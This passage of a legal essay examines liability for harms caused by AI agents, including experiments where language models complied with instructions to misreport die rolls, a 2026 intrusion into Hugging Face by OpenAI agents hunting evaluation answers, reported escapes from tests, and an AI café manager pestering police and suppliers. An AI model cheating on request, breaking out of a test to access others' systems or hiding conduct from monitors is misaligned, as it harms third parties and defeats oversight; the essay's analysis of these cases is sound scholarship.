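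People also usually instruct AI agents in sentences. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a language model. They classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, though independent readers put the figure at 40%. Both figures are far below the roughly 85% for the dial. There was no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

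The human agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully far less often than the AI models did. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, and although they earned more if they followed their instructions, many refused to cheat and reported honestly. Llama 3.3 complied with instructions to cheat fully 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and misreporting a die roll is a small wrong that their makers may never have trained them to refuse. Still, an employer may run less risk of refusal by giving a dubious instruction to software than by giving it to staff.

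Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the dishonest requests. The most effective was a flat ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's message. It didn't always work, and the newer models were harder to restrain than GPT-4. But the user can write such a ban in one sentence. Under the Learned Hand formula, a user who leaves out "use only public sources" has skipped a precaution that takes almost no effort, so the omission looks careless even when the chance of harm is small.

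Economists had already found that people use human helpers to avoid responsibility. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had people repeatedly decide how much of $10 to share with a stranger, or hire an agent to decide for them. The strangers received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. No principal had to tell an agent to give little, because principals could keep hiring the agents who gave least. A user of AI agents can similarly replace an agent that finds no public prices with one that always returns a list, and so choose the second agent's method without asking for it.

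In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied who gets punished for an unfair decision when it can be delegated. In a group of four, one player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 points each to himself and a second player and 1 point each to the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. One of the two who stood to lose could then pay to punish the others. When the second player chose the unfair split, he received most of the punishment, and first players delegated much more often when punishment was possible. Both experiments used human helpers, whom other people could sensibly blame. If people shift blame to a program in the same way, no person will be held responsible.

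### Whether the software's conduct can supply the intent

In the folder case, the subagent picked the rival's office, found a courier and wrote a false story that got the courier to go. A person who did all that would almost certainly have intended a theft.

Ayres and Balkin think AI programs create risks without intending anything, so they would hold the people and companies behind the programs to objective standards such as reasonable care. A company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software. In the folder case, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would let software hire strangers without review. The court could answer that without a theory of what happens inside a language model.

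Some wrongs exist only if somebody had a particular state of mind. The tort of deceit, for example, requires a speaker who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If the statement "left behind" can only count as careless, a courier who gets into trouble by believing it has a weaker claim against the company than if an employee had lied.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, call the position of Ayres and Balkin "metaphysical denial". They argue that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, and has never used it simply to describe what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who said he had signed away his farm as a joke had to sell it, because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious agreement. American statutes on electronic contracts bind a company to deals its software makes unsupervised, because the decision to deploy the software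 supplies the intent. Companies can be guilty of crimes although they have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose and attribute it to the principal. Gervais and Nay do not think this requires making AI agents legal persons.

Their argument works well for contracts, where the other side needs to rely on what it was told. It is weaker for crimes. A company is usually guilty because some employee had the guilty mind, and nobody at the company in the folder case did. Gervais and Nay correctly cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952) to show that courts infer intent from circumstances. But Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and said he believed the Air Force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether he really believed it.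 Inferring a defendant's thoughts from evidence is very different from assigning a thought to a defendant who never had it. Gervais and Nay's narrower proposal for criminal law, a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences, avoids this objection because it is based on the human decision to deploy.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use the software's conduct only as evidence about people. Their leading example resembles the folder case. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates subagents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The general instruction shows neither specific knowledge of the copying nor wilful blindness to it. Mukherjee and Chang would have a court examine three observable features of the software:

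- how it pursues goals, as a proxy for intent
- what it can predict, as a proxy for foresight
- what safety measures it has, as a proxy for the standard of care

The court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

In the folder case, the safety measures would be the most useful of the three features. If the subagent could hire anyone without review, that is direct evidence that the company running it chose not to require review. The other two features describe the software, so a court needs more evidence to connect them to a person. The subagent may have been able to predict that the courier would take the rival's property, but this doesn't show that anyone at the company could. The connection is stronger if the company had seen the software behave like this in testing,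 though the test results would then be good evidence even without the framework.

Mukherjee and Chang also warn that the person nearest to the harm may become what Elish called a moral crumple zone. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor consider sanctions on the AI itself in *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024). Their example is a trading system that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They accept that blaming either the designer or the machine would be wrong, but argue that a sanction could still deter a system that weighs gains against losses, because the system would count the expected penalty as a loss.

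Economists use a simple model for this. An offender who cares only about money will offend when the gain, G, is more than the probability of detection, p, multiplied by the penalty, F:

G > p × F

A penalty that an AI system responds to also gives it a reason to hide what it does. If manipulating the market is worth $10,000 and regulators detect one case in ten, a penalty of $150,000 has an expected cost of $15,000 and deters the system. If the system can halve the chance of detection, the expected cost falls to $7,500 and manipulation becomes profitable again.

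The penalty also has to affect the software's behavior. A fine might influence a trading system whose explicit goal is profit, but an AI agent built on a language model usually has no money and no goal that a fine would affect. Its developer would have to build the penalty into its training, so in practice punishing the agent means making the developer retrain or withdraw it. A regulator can order either without calling it punishment, and neither would compensate anyone. Convicting the software might even help the people behind it, who could say that the law had already dealt with the offender.

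### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out "end to end". The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal security test.

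Nobody at OpenAI had told the AI agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, and OpenAI said they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

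The AI's motive was to find test answers, but that is not enough to support Fortune's conclusion that it "didn't know it was hacking". A student who breaks into an office to copy an exam has the same motive and still intends to break in. OpenAI would also struggle to call the intrusion a frolic, since the AI agents were still trying to complete their assigned task.

The evidence about OpenAI's staff is more useful for deciding fault. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an earlier alert, which OpenAI disclosed in a technical report on 26 August. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the AI agents. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

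A prosecutor considering a charge based on recklessness would probably begin with that decision. The staff may have been reckless if they saw a danger to outsiders and carried on, but they were careless at most if they saw only a misbehaving test. There is little independent evidence on this point because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. News reports up to early December mention no criminal charges against OpenAI or its staff.

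Two civil suits are under way, both in San Francisco Superior Court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, brought the first on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's claim that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing the access, "knowingly and without permission". LASST also relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the AI agents acted on their own. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and OpenAI's reply that the suit has no merit.

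Despite AB 316, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is a serious obstacle. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the allegation is that OpenAI knew hundreds of its AI agents were out of control. Even if that is true, it is different from knowing that they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Wilful blindness doesn't obviously substitute for that knowledge, because staff who investigate an alert and misjudge it have not tried to avoid the truth. Gervais and Nay's approach might help LASST if the court attributed the AI agents' apparent knowledge to OpenAI. But the case may end before the court considers this, because the computer crime law gives its right to sue to the owners of the affected computers and data, so LASST would need another basis for its claim.

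California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the second suit on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. Proving that OpenAI knew the safeguards were missing should be much easier than proving that it knew of the attack. The state also argues that the attack was foreseeable (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

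According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants the court to stop the alleged practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

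OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). There is some truth in this. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. But the argument may hurt OpenAI more than it helps, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every lab has identified. Courts have also long refused to treat common practice as proof of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held a tugboat company liable for sending out tugs without working radios, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

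Of the four answers, Ayres and Balkin's objective standard handles this case best. A court can ask what a careful lab would have done after dozens of incidents and a specific warning, without deciding what the AI agents intended. The third feature of Mukherjee and Chang's framework would lead to the same evidence, since the test environment did not contain the agents and nobody stopped the test in response to a monitoring alert. Punishing the AI agents would add little, because OpenAI can already retrain or retire the models and has more reason to do so if it has to pay.

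The case is also simpler than most chains of delegation. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so no court will have to divide the blame among companies. The shop owner who wanted lawful research had no monitoring tool, no earlier incidents and no alert, so would have a much better argument than OpenAI that the harm was unforeseeable.

Neither suit had led to a reported ruling by early December. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, has also subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls broke state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

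### What would settle the dispute

A ruling on foreseeability in the California case would help most, especially if the court specifies how specific the foreseen harm has to be. If earlier escapes of any kind are enough to make an intrusion foreseeable, most companies that test or deploy AI agents are now on notice. But if the earlier incidents must closely resemble the later one, a company could argue that nearly every new kind of failure was unforeseeable. A ruling in the LASST case on whether an AI agent's conduct can satisfy the "knowingly" requirement would be the most direct test so far of Gervais and Nay's argument. Either case could settle out of court, which would leave these questions unresolved.

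Better data would help in assessing both negligence and recklessness. Both depend on how large the risk was, and recklessness also depends on what the defendant knew about it. The complaint's figure of more than 80 incidents doesn't show how large the risk is, because it comes without a total number of tests. Eighty incidents in 1,000 tests would be a rate of 8%, while 80 in 10 million would be 0.0008%. Losing control of an AI agent also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent broke the law.

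Researchers could measure the rate of lawbreaking more directly by giving current AI agents thousands of ordinary tasks that have both a lawful route and an easier unlawful one. Some instructions would require lawful methods, some wouldn't mention methods, and some would ask the agent to leave its methods out of the report. Human employees could do a sample of the same tasks for comparison. If asking agents to leave out their methods raised the rate from one task in 1,000 to one in ten, an owner who had read the results and still gave that instruction would find it hard to deny having known the risk. If the wording made no difference and the rate stayed very low, the owner who wanted only lawful research would have a good defence even to a negligence claim.

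## What unwitting workers owe and what they are owed

If the owner has a good defence, the rival may sue the courier instead, who took the folder and whose name the marketplace should have on file. The courier is innocent of theft but may still be liable for conversion, which broadly means dealing with someone else's property as if one had the right to. A person can be liable for conversion without being dishonest or careless.

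### An honest courier can still owe money

In *Hollins v Fowler* (1875), an English cotton broker bought 13 bales from a fraudster in good faith and passed them on to a client for a commission. The House of Lords held the broker liable to the cotton's real owner. California courts take the same approach. In *Poggi v. Scott* (1914), the new owner of a building sold some barrels from its basement, thinking they were junk. The barrels contained wine that another man had stored there, and the Supreme Court of California held that the seller's honest mistake was no defence. The courier made much the same mistake about a folder that someone had supposedly left behind.

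Both countries soften the rule a little. In *Hollins*, Justice Blackburn thought carriers and warehouse keepers should not be liable if they only moved or stored goods for whoever had them. This exception probably doesn't help the courier, because the client never had the folder. American courts consider good faith when they decide whether an interference was serious enough to be conversion, so a courier who returned the folder within an hour might owe very little. German law is more lenient, since a claim for damages generally requires intent or negligence.

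The usual award is the value of what the defendant took. A folder of paper is worth a few dollars, but a tasker who collected a $20,000 machine on the same false story could owe $20,000 for a $35 job. The tasker could try to recover the money from the client. In *Adamson v Jarvis* (1827), an English auctioneer sold goods for a man who did not own them and had to compensate the real owner. The court let the auctioneer recover his loss from the man. A tasker who can't find the client can't use this right, which is a practical reason to tell taskers who they are working for.

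### When a tasker's suspicion counts as knowledge

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man agreed to drive a stranger's car from Mexico to the United States for $100. He knew the car had a hidden compartment but did not look inside. The compartment held 110 pounds of marijuana, and the appeals court upheld his conviction because he had deliberately avoided finding out. In the English case *Roper v Taylor's Central Garages* (1951), by contrast, Justice Devlin explained that someone who merely carelessly fails to ask what a reasonable person would have asked does not have knowledge.

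A courier who doesn't phone the rival's office has at most failed to ask. The courier would be in more trouble if the posting offered $500 for ten minutes' work, required a false name at reception and promised a bonus for not opening the folder. A courier who noticed these signs, concluded that the job was probably a theft and deliberately avoided asking would probably be wilfully blind.

A job that is one small step in a larger plan may show no such signs. Krook imagines an AI agent preparing a terrorist attack by hiring different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event is taking place and buy tickets. JURIST's July 2026 commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes a similar plan by a stalker. One worker notes when somebody leaves a building each morning, another photographs an address that the same person visits,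 and a third records which car is outside at night. The first worker has some reason for suspicion because the job is to watch a person, but the worker photographing the address has almost none.

A tasker is not wilfully blind just because they know that criminals use these marketplaces. Even a tasker who knew that about 17% of the RentAHuman posts in the February 2026 study were abusive would still expect an ordinary-looking job to be honest.

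Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person who moves criminal money can be guilty even if they only suspected where it came from. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), which concerned an earlier law, the Court of Appeal held that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. A tasker who forwards payments for an AI agent therefore runs a much greater risk of conviction than one who carries a folder.

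### Krook's proposal and the moral crumple zone

In the paper's introduction and conclusion, Krook proposes making taskers, as well as users, strictly liable for risks that have become common knowledge. In the section on taskers, however, Krook keeps the knowledge test for crimes and predicts that courts will develop a duty of reasonable care, so that a tasker who accepted a huge transfer of money without checking would be negligent. These rules are very different, since only a duty of care would excuse a courier who checked the posting carefully and was still mistaken.

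The duty of care is the better rule. Taskers can reasonably be expected to turn down a suspicious job, but knowing that AI agents sometimes break the law doesn't help them spot which job is the bad one. Strict liability would also fall on the person least able to bear it. If one job in 1,000 caused a $20,000 loss, the tasker who happened to take that job would get a bill they could not pay. A marketplace could spread that cost over every job, or turn away the riskiest ones.

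Since the tort of conversion already makes taskers strictly liable for property they take, Krook's proposal would have the most effect in criminal law. A criminal conviction could harm a tasker far more than a fine would, because it may also shut them out of later work.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system protects the technology. This is a reason to be wary of any rule that holds the nearest human responsible.

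One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, and the tank that operators used as a guide stayed full. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had chosen to keep the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

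Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they got more of the blame than their control over the plant justified. By that standard, a courier deserves some blame for ignoring a receptionist's warning, but hardly any for believing a plausible posting. The courier also had less information than the operators, who knew they were running a reactor.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place strict liability on the people who configure an AI agent. That is more sensible than placing it on taskers, because the people who configure the agent can stop it from hiring strangers. Adding a person to a chain of delegation doesn't necessarily make it safer or fairer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier industrial disasters, warns that a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors. For example, a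 company could shift liability to a tasker by paying them a dollar to click "approve".

### Studies of workers who answer for AI decisions

Researchers have studied employees who must answer for AI decisions more closely than taskers whom AI agents hire. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The five finance workers had to explain loan decisions that software had made. One said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical problems or natural disasters, circumstances the software gave the managers little way to consider.

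Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning workers remain answerable for decisions they no longer make. The doctors in the study still made the final decisions and mostly wanted help checking the software's suggestions. But the workers in each kind of role came almost entirely from one industry, so the study can't separate the effect of losing authority from the effect of working in a bank.

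Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, followed loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm, over periods of two to six years. All had to present AI decisions that they could not easily overrule. Experts who learned what their clients needed and tailored their explanations accordingly kept much of their authority. When experts didn't do this, their clients could neither understand nor accept the decisions. A courier at a reception desk is in a worse position than any of these experts, because the courier has no relationship with the rival and no explanation beyond the posting.

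People also seem to blame a human more when the human's partner is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Each participant read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, where it was unclear which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human. The researchers attribute the result to a belief that an AI has less freedom to act. The cases were hypothetical and the researchers had not preregistered the experiments, but the result was consistent across all four.

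An experiment with more than 1,200 managers seems to point the other way. Participants had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors (HCAMag, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). Some heard that an AI tool had written the documents, and others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that calling the AI an employee lowered the accountability managers assigned to individuals by 9 percentage points and raised the AI's by 8. Managers also found 18% fewer errors when the AI was called an employee.

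The two results are compatible because Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human colleague with an AI, while Kropp and colleagues changed what people called the AI. A company that gives its AI agent a name and a job title may therefore weaken its own managers' sense of responsibility, while outsiders still blame whichever person they can see.

### Who the tasker is working for

When software posts a job, JURIST asks whether the worker's contract is with the AI agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the marketplace. The best answer is usually the account's owner, because a company is generally bound by deals its software makes. But the owner can be hard to find, particularly on a site where an AI agent can open an account without a human operator. Concealing the owner also harms the worker more than it would with a human go-between, because someone can normally sue a human legal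 agent who conceals the principal but can't sue a program.

Whether the tasker is an employee is a separate question. JURIST argues that the case for employment grows stronger the more exactly an algorithm specifies the work. Courts have disagreed even about Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court held in *Uber v Aslam* (2021) that they were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

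JURIST's argument is only partly right, because customers often give contractors very exact specifications. Someone who orders a wedding cake may choose every flower on it without becoming the baker's employer. Control over how the work is done, regular work, and penalties for refusing work all matter more. A courier who does one job has a weak claim to be an employee, but a tasker who works for the same AI agent every day, at prices the agent sets, has a much stronger one.

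The company whose AI agent gives the orders and the marketplace that runs the account may also split control between them. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, describe a similar problem with subcontractors in German food delivery, and support making platforms employ their riders directly. Direct employment is workable for daily deliveries but would probably put a marketplace for one-hour jobs out of business. A more modest rule would make the marketplace guarantee the tasker's pay and provide injury cover, whoever the employer turns out to be.

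### Platform work law in December 2026

The EU's Platform Work Directive is the most ambitious law on this subject. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and that many have no sick pay or injury insurance. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) quotes a delivery rider in Cyprus on what would happen after an accident: "The company will not pay anything for me."

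Under the EU directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers also gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports.

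All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write this into national law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, points to Lithuania as the fourth. In the other 23 countries, a worker generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform yet, because directives bind governments, not companies.

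Even full implementation might not help the courier. The directive covers platforms that organise people's work using automated monitoring or decision-making. A site that only publishes job posts may fall outside that definition, and the AI agent that chooses and instructs the courier belongs to a customer of the site. The party with the most control over the work might then have no duties under the directive.

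### Laws on telling people about AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell those people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule should cover an AI agent that messages a courier, but it is less certain whether a job post counts as a direct interaction. The article also doesn't require anyone to reveal whom the AI is acting for, information that would be more useful to a courier with a claim to bring.

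American state laws mostly protect consumers, voters or employees:

- California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote.
- Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks.
- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring or dismissal.

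A tasker working as a contractor isn't clearly any of these. California's law might apply, since a tasker sells a service, but it requires intent to deceive, which would be hard to prove against someone whose software wrote the post.

New York's Freelance Isn't Free Act comes closer to what a tasker needs, although it doesn't mention AI. It requires a written contract with the hiring party's name and address once a worker's jobs for the same client total $800 within 120 days. A courier paid $35 a job would qualify on the 23rd job. Lawmakers could drop the threshold when software does the hiring, since filling in a name takes software almost no time.

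Disclosure helps only workers who can act on it. A tasker may decline a job when it is offered, but one who becomes suspicious after arriving and leaves could lose the fee and get a bad review. Salaried staff feel a milder version of this pressure. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that after the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A right to refuse should therefore include payment for time already spent and a person to call who can explain what the job is for.

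### People nobody hired

AI agents also take up the time of people who never agreed to work for them. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objects to this part of Andon Labs' café experiment. Mona, the AI manager, often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel mistaken orders. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and included a sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back for revision.

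Willison compares this to AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals in public. In 2025 its agents, attempting acts of kindness, infuriated Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, by sending him unsolicited emails thanking him for his work. Willison considers the café worse because a mistaken order is harder to ignore than an unwanted email. He wants a human operator to approve outgoing actions that affect other people.

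People who run such trials can reply that a simulated supplier or police office would not have revealed these problems. It is better to discover them in one café, with a company on hand to pay for the mistakes, than after thousands of businesses have installed AI managers. This is a good argument for running the café but a weaker one for leaving out the approval step, because Andon Labs could have recorded the bad sketch and still stopped it before it reached the police.

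Suppliers have some protection, because they can hold the company to its orders or charge for cancellations. Police staff and strangers like Pike have no practical remedy for a few lost minutes. An AI agent can send each extra message with almost no effort, so the total time lost can grow quickly. If 1,000 emails take three minutes each to read and answer, the recipients lose 50 hours.

Academic researchers have faced the same complaint. In 2021, a Princeton University team suspended a study that had emailed website operators with questions about privacy law, after some recipients took the emails for legal threats. The lead researcher apologised. AI companies that experiment on the public could adopt the usual academic safeguard of an ethics review to decide when people must consent. Approving every message would exhaust a human reviewer, so approval is probably best kept for first contact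 with a stranger, mass emails and requests to public bodies.

### What marketplaces could do and how to test it

A marketplace is often the only party that can see the tasker, the account and the account's other jobs. It could label posts by the software connection they came through, instead of letting posters describe themselves as human. It could also verify who is paying and show that name to the tasker. For jobs that involve collecting property or watching a person, it could require a stated purpose and a phone number for somebody who can confirm it. Comparing an account's posts with one another might catch JURIST's three surveillance errands, though a careful stalker would spread them over several sites.

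It isn't clear how workers would respond to disclosure. Luna, the AI manager in San Francisco, predicted that it would put off good applicants, and some evidence from sales supports this. Xueming Luo and colleagues found in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) that purchases fell by about 80% when a chatbot identified itself before a sales call. Job applicants may be more tolerant. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, and 78% of those offered a choice picked an AI interviewer over a human one.

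Neither study tested whether disclosure helps people avoid harmful work. A marketplace could test this by posting the same jobs in several versions and assigning workers to them at random. One version would have no label, another would state that an AI agent had posted the job, and a third would add the client's name and a way to check the purpose. Some jobs would be plainly innocent, and others would resemble the folder job but use an office that had secretly agreed to take part, so that nobody lost anything. The researchers would need to pay everyone and explain the deception afterwards.

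If the AI label reduced acceptance of suspicious and innocent jobs equally, it would only be making workers wary of AI. Disclosure would be working as its supporters hope if giving workers the client's name and a contact led them to ask questions about the suspicious jobs and refuse more of them, while still taking the innocent ones. Detecting a drop in acceptance from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 workers for each version. A site that advertises more than 787,000 profiles could supply that many, provided enough of the profiles belong to people looking for work.
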